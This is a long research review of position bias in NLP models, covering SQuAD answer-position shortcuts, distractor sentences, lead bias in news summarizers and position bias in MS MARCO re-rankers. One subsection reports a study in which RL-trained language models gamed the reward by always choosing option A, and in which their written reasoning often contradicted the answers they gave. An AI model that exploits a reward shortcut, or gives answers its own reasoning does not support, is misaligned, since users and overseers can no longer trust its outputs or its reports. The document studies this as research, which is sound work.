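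- j − s if it comes before the answer,
- 0 if it is inside the answer,
- j − e if it comes after the answer.

d is whichever of these values is closest to zero. One SQuAD passage says that a magazine called The Juggler "is released twice a year", and the question is "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" The answer is "twice". The nearest shared word is "is", two words earlier, so d = −2. Common words such as "is" and "in" count, because they can be useful clues. A model could find this answer by looking just to the right of a shared word, wherever in the passage the sentence happened to be.

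The researchers trained BERT on subsets of SQuAD restricted to certain values of d, then tested it on every value. They also tried learned mixing, the method that had worked for first-sentence answers. This time the bias-only model was a BERT model whose input was a row of ones and zeros showing which passage words also appeared in the question. It could learn any pattern of distances in the training data, so the researchers didn't have to specify one in advance. The table shows F1 for five of the seven test groups.

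| Training questions | Remedy | d ≤ −3 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 82.19 | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 | 81.43 |
| d ≤ −1 | None | 78.17 | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 | 69.54 |
| d ≤ −1 | Learned mixing | 77.00 | 86.25 | 74.26 | 82.66 | 75.94 |
| d = 0 | None | 60.75 | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 | 52.88 |
| d = 0 | Learned mixing | 65.09 | 72.51 | 81.32 | 68.29 | 59.54 |
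| d ≥ 1 | None | 68.03 | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 | 75.42 |
| d ≥ 1 | Learned mixing | 71.17 | 79.97 | 71.33 | 87.53 | 74.24 |

Without a remedy, BERT scored 12 to 29 points lower on distances missing from its training set than it did when trained on all of SQuAD. A few of those points are due to the smaller training sets, which had 21,266 to 33,256 questions. The rest is a clear positional effect, though much smaller than that of first-sentence training.

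Learned mixing recovered about half of the loss in some settings and almost none in others. It worked best for BERT trained on examples where the words shared with the question are to the left of the answer, raising the score at d = 1 by 11 points and lowering it at d = −1 by about 2. It did little for the model trained on d = 0, perhaps because that model had only seen answers that contain a word from the question.

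With the full training set, BERT scored around 90 or higher when the nearest word shared with the question was one or two words from the answer, and about 82 when it was farther. Shinoda and colleagues link this to how often each distance occurs in training. Frequency can't explain everything, since d = 0 is common and BERT still scores lower there than at d = 2 on either side. Mikula and colleagues found evidence that the distant answers aren't simply harder. They applied their measure of shortcut reliance to SQuAD's human annotators as well as to models, and of their seven features, only answer length made a considerable difference to people, while distance from a question word did not.

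The remedy barely changed the scores on full SQuAD. The score on questions that share no words with the passage rose from 67.11 to 80.44, but there are only 15 such questions, so two more correct answers would account for the whole gain. The researchers call this result unreliable.

Testing on a different dataset does not reliably expose these cues either. Mikula and colleagues trained a larger RoBERTa on several question answering datasets and found that it learned each of its SQuAD shortcuts from at least one other dataset as well. A model trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, relied more heavily on all of them. They also tried a method that lowers a model's confidence on questions a shortcut can answer. When they applied it to distance from question words, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but reliance on that distance also rose by 1.1 points, so the higher score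 was not evidence that the method had worked as intended.

### A distracting sentence at the end

Models can also learn to ignore certain positions in a passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, extended SQuAD passages with a final sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the new sentence might say that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. A program changed the names, numbers and key words in the question, inserted a fake answer and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar.

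The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each model was tested with whichever of several candidate sentences lowered its score the most. With one candidate picked at random, BiDAF's F1 still fell from 75.5 to 45.7, while people lost only 3.4 points.

To make BiDAF less vulnerable to distracting sentences, Jia and Liang added one to every training passage, combined the altered passages with the original data and retrained the model.

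| Test passages | Original training | With distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, different fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model seemed to have almost overcome the problem until Jia and Liang tested it with the distractor in a different place and with new fake answers. The original program had only one fake answer for each type of answer, so every fake person was "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned both to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Their figures don't separate the effects of these two habits.

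Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the effect of the distractor's position from that of its fake answers. They used a stronger model, a version of BiDAF with extra components, and made a fifth of its training examples adversarial. After training with the original kind of distractor, the model scored 79.55 when that kind of distractor came at the end of the text and 51.96 when it came at the start. Also using new fake answers lowered the score to 46.85. Position therefore accounted for almost 28 of the 33 points lost.

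They then varied only where the distractor went during training, drawing the fake answers from a large pool.

| Distractor in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Scores also fell gradually as the distractor's position in training moved further from its position in the test. When the test distractor was at the start, a model trained with the distractor always in third place scored 72.79, and one trained with it always in sixth place scored 64.42. Random placement worked because position no longer indicated which sentence was the distractor. The model trained this way scored about 3 points below the best specialized model on each test, and Wang and Bansal argue that the specialized model's extra points come from the positional cue.

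These models probably learned a combined rule, such as avoiding answers in a last sentence that looks very much like the question, rather than ignoring the last sentence altogether. If they had ignored every last sentence, they would have missed ordinary answers there, yet training with distractors at the end lowered the score on unchanged passages by less than a point in both studies. A combined rule like this is hard to detect by grouping ordinary test questions by answer position, since it only matters when a distractor is present.

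### Newer models and the order of options

These experiments used models from 2019 or earlier, all trained to mark answers in a passage. The nearest recent equivalent concerns the order of multiple-choice options, which differs from position bias inside a text but comes from a similar flaw in the training data. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train language models with up to 14 billion parameters on 1,266 math problems whose correct option was always A. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer and receives a reward when the answer is right.

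On 135 new problems with shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same model got 82% right after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is larger than Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the reason may be that a model that already solves nearly every training problem has little reward to gain from a shortcut.

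The models' written reasoning shows that they had not necessarily lost the skill. In one problem about juice box prices, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. On 66% of the problems, a model acting as judge classified Qwen's reasoning as supporting the right answer even though its chosen option was wrong. Under a stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, the figure was 19%.

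Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. This small test suggests that balanced data can remove the bias on one kind of question but not on others.

Models may develop position bias without a skewed training set. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, putting five solved examples in the prompt made option-order bias worse in some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model from late 2025. The correct options in such examples may be unevenly distributed, and a model could pick up that pattern from the prompt alone. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of them.

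## News summarization: picking the opening sentences

Journalists usually put the main facts first, so position is a good guide to what belongs in a summary of a news article. In SQuAD, by contrast, Ko and colleagues had to remove two-thirds of the training questions to make position a reliable guide to the answer. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers found that summarizers trained on ordinary news articles relied heavily on position. In the last of these studies, a model that received no words scored almost as well as one that did.

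### Extractive summaries and ROUGE

An extractive summarizer scores every sentence in the article and copies the highest-scoring ones into the summary, up to a length limit. An abstractive summarizer writes its own sentences.

ROUGE, the standard score for both, measures word overlap with a reference summary, usually a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "Bangladesh beat Pakistan by 79 runs" and the summary is "Bangladesh beat Pakistan in Dhaka". The texts share three words, out of six in the reference and five in the summary, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is about 55. They also share two word pairs, out of five in the reference and four in the summary, so the ROUGE-2 F1 is about 44.

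The main dataset is CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 287,000 training articles and uses editors' bullet points as reference summaries. The bullet points don't show which sentences a summarizer should copy, so researchers search each article for the sentences that together give the highest ROUGE score, and often train models to pick those. The same search gives the "oracle" summary, an approximate ceiling for extractive systems.

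The Lead-3 baseline summarizes a news article by copying its first three sentences. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of how much the quality of these summaries varies. In a report on a cricket match, the first three sentences match the reference summary almost word for word. Another article opens with "Standing up for what you believe. What does it cost you?", but its reference summary is about a pizzeria in Indiana that shut down after an online threat. Lead-3 still gets a ROUGE-1 of about 40 on CNN/Daily Mail, and several trained summarizers of the time beat it by less than two points.

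### Training on shuffled articles

In *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) trained summarizers on articles with shuffled sentences and tested them on articles in normal order. A model can't learn where important sentences usually appear from shuffled articles, so if it scored much lower than a model trained on unshuffled ones, that would suggest the second model had depended on position.

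The experiments used three news datasets, along with personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings and medical journal articles. The table gives ROUGE-2 recall, the share of adjacent word pairs in the reference summary that also appear in the generated summary. The lead baseline copies the opening of the text up to a word limit.

| Dataset | Lead | Normal training | Shuffled training | Oracle |
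|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 25.0 |

On all three news datasets, shuffled training lowered the model's score from above the lead baseline to below it. It made no significant difference on the Reddit stories and slightly raised the score on meetings. The score also fell on the medical articles, but their openings make poor summaries, so the model may have learned that useful sentences come elsewhere in the text.

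Words seemed to matter surprisingly little in news. When Kedzie and colleagues blanked out every noun in training and testing, a similar model's score fell only from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN/Daily Mail, but from 5.5 to 3.8 on meetings. On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences the normally trained model picked were in the lead summary, although 28.3% of the sentences it had learned from were in the second half of their articles.

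However, shuffling also destroys each sentence's context, which a model might need to judge what is important. The results for stories and meetings are only weak evidence against this explanation because those test sets have just 48 stories and 20 meetings.

### Reversed articles and stray sentences

Grenander and colleagues also reversed the order of the sentences to separate position from context. In another version, they inserted a random sentence from elsewhere in the dataset at the top of each article. They trained BanditSum, a 2018 summarizer, on each version of CNN/Daily Mail and tested each trained model on every version. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

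| Training articles | Tested on original | Shuffled | Reversed | Stray first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Lead-3) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 | 27.67 |
| Original | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 | 31.71 |
| Shuffled | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 | 29.97 |
| Reversed | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 | 21.63 |
| Stray first sentence | 33.21 | 26.07 | 20.70 | 33.41 |

Reversing an article's sentences keeps each one next to its old neighbors, and BanditSum's network reads the sentences in both directions, so the model loses little context. It did almost as well when trained and tested on reversed articles (33.59) as on normal ones (33.85). But the model trained on reversed articles got only 21.35 on normal ones. A learned preference for the end of the article can explain this drop of 12 points, which is too large to plausibly come from missing context.

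BanditSum did not rely on position alone. The stray sentence lowered Lead-3's score by five points but lowered the normally trained BanditSum's by only about two, so BanditSum must have left it out of many summaries.

The model trained on shuffled articles scored about 30 on every test, which makes it the most robust of the five. On normal articles, though, it scored almost two points below Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences. A developer choosing by the ordinary benchmark would pick Lead-3 over it.

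About 70% of the sentences BanditSum normally picked were among the first three in the article, compared with 27% for the oracle. This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because news articles are repetitive and the oracle will choose a later sentence over an equally good early one if the later one shares one more word with the reference summary.

### A summarizer that sees no words

In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021) isolated the effect of sentence position. Their summarizer normally receives two vectors for each sentence, one for its words and one for its place in the article. They trained one version with both vectors, one with only the word vector and one with only the position vector, all on CNN/Daily Mail. They then tested all three on that dataset and on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence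 summaries and much less position skew. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Summarizer | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 (first sentence only for XSum) | 40.30 | 16.32 |
| Position only | 40.13 | 16.22 |
| Words only | 37.82 | 18.29 |
| Words and position | 41.02 | 16.79 |
| Oracle | 56.04 | 30.98 |

The position-only model has no access to an article's words, yet on CNN/Daily Mail it scored within 0.9 points of the full model and 0.2 points of Lead-3. The oracle scored about 16 points higher than the position-only model, so the full model's access to the words closed only about 6% of that gap.

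The full model may still have used the words. In the previous experiment, Lead-3 on shuffled articles, which amounts to picking three random sentences, had an average ROUGE of 22.81. On the same type of average, the words-only model gets 29.24, the position-only model 31.29 and the full model 32.27. The comparison is rough because the test articles differ, but it suggests that either cue alone provides most of the gain over random selection and that adding the other helps only a little. One reason may be that opening sentences have a distinctive style, which Kedzie and colleagues suspected their models were mostly learning to recognize.

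On XSum, removing position information raised the score from 16.79 to 18.29. The full model had learned to favor opening sentences on CNN/Daily Mail, which was less useful for XSum articles.

The same weakness exists within CNN/Daily Mail. Following a method from Grenander and colleagues, Xing and colleagues ranked the test articles by how early the oracle's sentences appear and took 100 articles from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The scores are again averages of the three ROUGE measures.

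| Summarizer | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 49.33 | 30.90 | 19.80 |
| Position only | 48.65 | 30.97 | 19.70 |
| Words and position | 44.30 | 31.91 | 22.65 |
| Oracle | 49.51 | 47.02 | 43.81 |

Lead-3 nearly matches the oracle on the early articles because the selection favors articles whose first three sentences are the best choice. The late articles are more informative. The oracle scores 43.81 on them, so they contain good sentences, but the full model finds few of these and beats the position-only model by just three points.

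The remedies from these studies helped only a little. Grenander and colleagues added a loss term that pushes BanditSum's score for each sentence toward its own ROUGE. This raised average ROUGE by 0.15 points on the whole test set and by 0.33 on late articles. Xing and colleagues trained a second network to predict a sentence's position from the summarizer's internal vectors, and trained the summarizer to make those predictions fail. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.41 points on XSum, about a quarter of the gain from removing position altogether, and fell by 0.14 on CNN/Daily Mail.

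Learned mixing, which had worked well on SQuAD, slightly lowered ROUGE-1 on both datasets. A likely reason is that, unlike on SQuAD, the position-only model can perform almost all of the news summarization task by itself, so the main model has little left to learn.

### Is position a legitimate cue?

Favoring the opening sentences seems appropriate for a summarizer if real articles put the important content first. Xing and colleagues accept this for models that will only summarize texts with a similar tendency to put important content early.

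*When Less Is Enough* (2026) supports using position in news. It tested two language models on writing headlines for Bengali news articles. On BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.755 with the first three paragraphs and 0.754 with the full article, so the rest of the article did not measurably improve its headlines.

In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) define position bias in a way that accounts for the objection. They count a model as biased only if it draws on different parts of the article than human summaries do. To measure this, they divide each article into ten segments, match each summary sentence to the most similar article sentence, and count the matches in each segment. They do the same for the human summaries, then compute the Wasserstein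 distance between the two distributions, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other.

Comparing the sentence positions a model picks with those people pick is a sensible way to avoid blaming the model for journalists' habit of putting important information first, but it can't show whether the model uses an article's content. A program that ignored the words and drew positions at random from the human distribution would have a distance of about zero from that distribution, even though it would pick the wrong sentences in individual articles.

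On CNN/Daily Mail, a model with a ROUGE-1 score of 41 might be finding the important content or just picking the opening sentences, since Lead-3, which takes the first three sentences of each article, scores 40. A much higher score is better evidence that a model finds the important content. PEGASUS, an abstractive model from 2019, scored 44.17 after training on the dataset, and position alone is unlikely to explain its four-point lead over Lead-3. Some of that lead may come from wording sentences more like the editors' bullet points.

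The objection therefore justifies using position in news, but it doesn't show that the score measures summarizing skill. A news site can copy opening sentences without a model, so it needs a trained summarizer mainly for articles with uninformative openings, and these have little effect on the average score. For other kinds of text, choosing sentences by position can work poorly. In Kedzie and colleagues' results, the lead baseline gets less than a quarter of the oracle's score on meetings and less than 40% of it on medical articles.

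### Opening sentences as free training data

The inverted pyramid can also help train a summarizer that doesn't copy the opening. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, removed the first three sentences from news articles and trained models to write them from the rest. The removed sentences serve as the reference summary for each suitable article, so no editor has to write one.

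Not every opening is a good summary, so the researchers kept only articles in which at least 65% of the content words in the first three sentences also appeared later. This filter, along with length limits and other checks, removed about 95% of the collected articles and left 21.4 million. The researchers continued training BART and T5, two general-purpose text-generation models, on these articles, then tested the models without any training on the target datasets.

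BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 19.26 to 26.18 on XSum, where copying the first sentence gets 16.30. Human judges gave its XSum summaries 4.25 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.17 for the copied sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART improved from 32.83 to 40.52, about the same as Lead-3, while T5 fell from 39.68 to 38.47.

The method uses the same skew that encouraged other summarizers to pick the opening, but it hides the opening during training and has the model reproduce it from the rest of the article. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model must therefore gather the main points from what remains, since copying the first remaining sentences would rarely reproduce the hidden ones.

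### Where newer models draw from

Early large language models often favored the start of a text too. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) traced the word pairs in summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, back to the source texts. Across ten datasets, the models' summaries generally drew more on the first fifth of the source than human summaries did. Using a different method, Chhabra and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to the human pattern on CNN/Daily Mail, but on XSum they favored the opening much more than human summaries did.

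Later evidence suggests a weaker effect in news. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on news interviews. Between 4.0% and 6.1% of the summaries were clearly more similar to the first third of the interview than to the middle third. The study didn't count summaries that were more similar to the middle third, so the net preference for the opening could be smaller.

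Moving the same text to a different position is a better test, because the importance of the content stays fixed. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. An article's BERTScore against the summary was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first than when it came second or third. ROUGE-L and a measure of factual consistency showed no significant effect. This is evidence of a modest primacy bias, but only on one topic and for the order of articles rather than of sentences within an article.

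Models summarizing long documents do not always favor the start. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports that models without special training tended to neglect evidence from the middle, although human summaries drew evenly on the source in all but one of the datasets.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human judges found the human summaries more informative. The models' summaries followed the order of the source more closely, but a summary can do that and still cover the whole source, so this isn't evidence of lead bias.

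*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at which parts of a text models cover. The study used a language model to match each sentence in summaries of 150 novels to the chapters it described, and compared summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Wikipedia's plot summaries. The models emphasized the ends of the novels more than the human writers did, the opposite of what a habit learned from news would produce. On four test novels, the automated matching reached an F1 of 80 against matches made by two human experts.

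## MS MARCO passages: re-rankers that favor the start of a passage

Position skew in news comes from how journalists write, but in MS MARCO's short web passages it may come from how Microsoft built the dataset. Hofstätter and colleagues found that re-rankers trained on these passages learn to favor the start, and score higher on the usual test set because of it.

### How the passages got their labels

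For each real search query in the *MS MARCO* dataset, Bing found web documents and software extracted about ten passages from them (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). Human editors saw these passages as a ranked list, wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. For the query "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", a relevant passage lists who is eligible, starting with Canadian citizens.

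The collection has 1,010,916 questions and 8,841,823 passages. The passages average 56 words, according to Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*

The editors' marks also serve as labels for a ranking task. A system receives a question and 1,000 passages found by BM25, a keyword method that counts query words and ignores their order. The system must rank the passages by how likely they are to contain the answer.

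Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) report in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* that 94% of the 6,980 development queries have only one labeled passage, which is why the benchmark uses MRR. But the editors didn't have to mark every passage with an answer, or choose the best one. Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the labeled passage with the top result of a BERT-based ranking system on the 5,112 queries where the two differed. The crowdworkers preferred the system's result 59% of the time. A label therefore shows that an editor used a passage, and an unlabeled passage may be just as good.

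SQuAD's crowdworkers started from the text instead. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave them one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and about four minutes to write up to five questions on it. A worker writing five questions on one paragraph will probably use several parts of it. To turn SQuAD into a ranking task, Hofstätter and colleagues pooled 20,239 paragraphs and treated the paragraph each question was written from as the relevant result.

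### The skew and its possible causes

The researchers looked for each answer's words in its passage and recorded where they appeared. In MS MARCO, the answers were heavily concentrated near the start of the passage. In SQuAD, they were spread much more evenly, although about a third were in the first sentence.

Matching works less well for MS MARCO because the editors wrote their own answers. Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues analyzed the same skew earlier in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020) and could match only 176,013 answers, or 32%. These are presumably the answers closest to a passage's wording. If editors were especially likely to copy opening sentences, the skew among the other 68% could be weaker.

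The 2020 study suggests that the editors stopped reading a passage too soon when its opening didn't contain the answer. This is plausible because ten passages of average length add up to about 560 words per question, and an editor who had already found an answer had little reason to read the rest carefully.

The extraction software is another possible cause. If it tended to start passages at the text that matched the query, answers would come early no matter how carefully the editors read.

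### Annotators who saw one snippet at a time

The 2020 study tested whether people reading a short text favor its start. The researchers took 1,990 web documents that expert assessors had judged relevant to one of 43 queries and cut them into snippets of up to 130 words. Then 87 computer science students graded the snippets and highlighted the relevant words. They saw one snippet at a time, and each document's snippets came in random order. The dataset is called FiRA.

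Half of the time, the researchers cut the snippet in the middle and showed the second half first. They later mapped the highlighted words back to their original positions.

The swap matters because two tendencies could cancel out in normal snippets. If the relevant words were mostly in the second half but the students favored whatever they read first, their highlights could still be spread evenly. In swapped snippets, where the second half comes first, both tendencies would lead the students to highlight words from the second half, and the skew would be obvious.

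The students showed no preference for the start in either version. They highlighted 31% of the words on average, so the even spread wasn't due to highlighting nearly everything. In normal snippets, they highlighted fewer words only in the first and last tenth. In swapped snippets, this dip moved to the original middle, which was now at the top and bottom of the screen. The researchers think the text at the edges lacked context because the sentences around it were missing.

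FiRA makes it unlikely that people generally stop reading a short text after the first sentence or two. It doesn't show that the ranked list caused the skew in MS MARCO, because the two projects also differed in other ways. FiRA's students had to highlight words, for example, and the researchers cut FiRA's snippets by length, regardless of where the query matched. But FiRA supports the view that there is no good reason for a re-ranker to favor any part of a short passage, even though relevant snippets were more common near the start of whole documents.

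### Cutting and swapping the passages

Relabeling hundreds of thousands of queries would have been impractical, so in 2021 Hofstätter and colleagues changed the passages instead. They cut each one at a random word and swapped the two parts. For a passage of n words and a random number r, the new order is

wᵣ₊₁ … wₙ w₁ … wᵣ

Take a passage with 12 words and the query "what are spruce needles like".

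- Original: Spruce needles are stiff and short. Most spruces grow in cool climates.
- Cut after the eighth word: grow in cool climates. Spruce needles are stiff and short. Most spruces

The answer, "stiff and short", moves from words 4–6 to words 8–10. If every value of r from 1 to n is equally likely, each word is equally likely to end up in any position. This spreads the answers almost evenly over the passage, wherever they were before. The labels remain valid because they apply to whole passages.

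The cut occasionally splits the answer. A five-word answer has four gaps between its words, so a cut in a 56-word passage splits it about 7% of the time. Cutting between sentences would avoid this. The researchers tried it in a pilot, but too many MS MARCO passages had no punctuation.

### Two tests, two winners

The researchers trained three kinds of re-ranker, each on the original passages and on the rotated ones.

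- Joint BERT reads the query and the passage together and outputs a score.
- Separate BERT compares one vector for the query with one for the passage, as a dense retriever does.
- TK is a much smaller model that computes a vector for every word, then compares each query word with each passage word.

None of these models has to output a position, unlike the SQuAD models that mark where an answer starts and ends. They can still learn position bias because of how they train. Each training step compares a relevant passage, with score s⁺, and an irrelevant one, with score s⁻. The loss is

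max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻)

where m is a fixed margin. It reaches zero once the relevant passage is ahead by at least m. If relevant passages usually match the query near the start, and irrelevant ones contain query words anywhere, giving more weight to early matches helps widen the gap.

The table shows MRR on 48,598 MS MARCO test queries, with the passages in their original order and rotated.

| Re-ranker | Training passages | Original test | Rotated test |
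|---|---|---|---|
| Joint BERT | Original | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Joint BERT | Rotated | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Separate BERT | Original | 0.316 | 0.276 |
| Separate BERT | Rotated | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| TK | Original | 0.312 | 0.254 |
| TK | Rotated | 0.298 | 0.296 |

With ordinary training, joint BERT loses 0.036 on the rotated test, the same loss as if the labeled passage dropped from first to second place on about 7% of queries. TK loses 0.058, the most of the three. BM25 finds the same candidates for the original and rotated passages because it ignores word order, so the losses come from the re-rankers.

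All three models score 0.011 to 0.015 higher on the original test with ordinary training, but 0.019 to 0.042 higher on the rotated test with rotated training. There are so many queries that the choice of test queries can't plausibly explain these gaps, although scores may vary somewhat from one training run to the next.

MS MARCO's public leaderboard ranks systems by MRR on hidden queries from the same source, so it should also favor ordinary training. A team that rotated its training passages would see its score fall and would probably drop the idea, even if its users needed answers from all parts of a passage.

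The organizers worried about this kind of problem. In *MS MARCO*, a later paper about the leaderboard, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) considered whether models were learning quirks of the labels and would lose their gains under a different labeling scheme. They point to tests in which assessors graded many results per query, where models trained on MS MARCO still improved greatly on older methods.

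The large gains also appear on the rotated test. Joint BERT's 0.336 is still about twice the 0.165 that a keyword baseline scored on MS MARCO's development set in 2018, though the queries differ. Position bias matters more when two neural models have close scores, because a lead of 0.015 may come entirely from favoring the positions where the labeled answers usually appear.

Hofstätter and colleagues regard the scores after rotated training as the models' true effectiveness. These scores better reflect how well a model handles answers in any position, but they still depend on MS MARCO's incomplete labels, so a model that ranks a good unlabeled passage first loses credit on both tests.

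### Does rotation just damage the text?

Rotation moves the answer, but it also joins the end of the passage to the beginning and, in most passages, splits a sentence. A model that has never seen such text might do badly on it without having any position bias, and training on rotated passages might help only because the model gets used to these breaks.

Rau and Kamps found a similar effect when they altered the text much more heavily. They trained a BERT re-ranker on normal MS MARCO text, then shuffled all the words within each test query and passage. The re-ranker's nDCG@10 fell from 0.690 to 0.518. Another BERT re-ranker, trained on shuffled text, scored 0.667 on the shuffled test, so most of the first model's loss came from unfamiliar text rather than missing information.

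SQuAD makes a good comparison because its answers were already fairly evenly spread. Rotation breaks its paragraphs in the same way but hardly changes the overall distribution of answers. The table gives MRR for models trained and tested on SQuAD.

| Re-ranker | Training passages | Original test | Rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint BERT | Original | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| Joint BERT | Rotated | 0.894 | 0.885 |
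| Separate BERT | Original | 0.734 | 0.738 |
| Separate BERT | Rotated | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| TK | Original | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| TK | Rotated | 0.820 | 0.816 |

With ordinary training, no model loses more than 0.008, or about 1%, and separate BERT gains slightly. Rotated training, which exposes models to the breaks, also helps very little on the rotated SQuAD test. It improves on ordinary training by 0.001 for both BERT models and by 0.005 for TK. On the rotated MS MARCO test, the corresponding gains are 0.019, 0.031 and 0.042.

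The comparison has two weaknesses. SQuAD's paragraphs average 117 words, according to *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), so a single cut disturbs a smaller part of the text than in MS MARCO. SQuAD is also an easier ranking task. Joint BERT scores near the maximum on it, so the relevant paragraph may stay first even when its score drops. Separate BERT is better evidence because its score of 0.734 is well below the maximum and rotation still did no harm.

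MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, shuffled the sentences of each passage, keeping each sentence intact, and checked whether a model's score changed by more than a small threshold. Their measure runs from −1, if the shuffled version always scores lower, to +1, if it always scores higher. Three models trained on MS MARCO got −0.13 (BERT), −0.16 (T5) and −0.18 (EPIC, an efficient model based on BERT). BM25 got exactly 0, as expected.

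These models therefore tended to prefer the original order, though much less strongly than when the researchers shuffled every word (−0.38 for BERT and −0.72 for T5). MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that the models may prefer early answers or respond to the order in which a text introduces its topics. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. Its results fit those on rotated passages but would be weak evidence of position bias by themselves.

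### Position inside the word vectors

TK is the easiest of the three models to examine. It gives every position in the passage equal weight when it adds up its word comparisons, so it can favor early matches only if the word vectors depend on position.

To measure this dependence, Hofstätter and colleagues compared vectors of the same word in different passages. Suppose "river" is the 5th word of one passage and the 25th of another, a distance of 20. They computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and averaged the similarities over all pairs of occurrences at the same distance. Call this average A(d) for distance d. Their measure, called MATS, is the average gap between A at the smallest distance and A at each distance:

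MATS = mean over d of [A(smallest distance) − A(d)]

If position made no difference, A would be the same at every distance and MATS would be 0. If the similarity were 0.9 at the smallest distance and averaged 0.7 over all distances, MATS would be 0.2.

| Training passages | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.176 | 0.056 |
| Rotated | 0.021 | 0.007 |

After ordinary training, TK's word vectors depended on position about three times as much with MS MARCO as with SQuAD. Rotated training cut this dependence to about an eighth on both datasets. This suggests that the skew in the training data carries over into the word vectors, where TK can use it.

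But MATS doesn't measure which positions a model favors or whether the dependence is harmful. On SQuAD, the eightfold drop barely changed TK's ranking scores. MATS is more useful for explaining how TK could become biased than for predicting how much the bias would lower its score.

The researchers also tried a Transformer, the type of network behind all three models, that encodes distances between words instead of absolute positions, but it brought no improvement. Ko and colleagues had suggested that encoding distances made XLNet less biased on SQuAD, but this result gives little reason to expect it to fix the bias in re-rankers.

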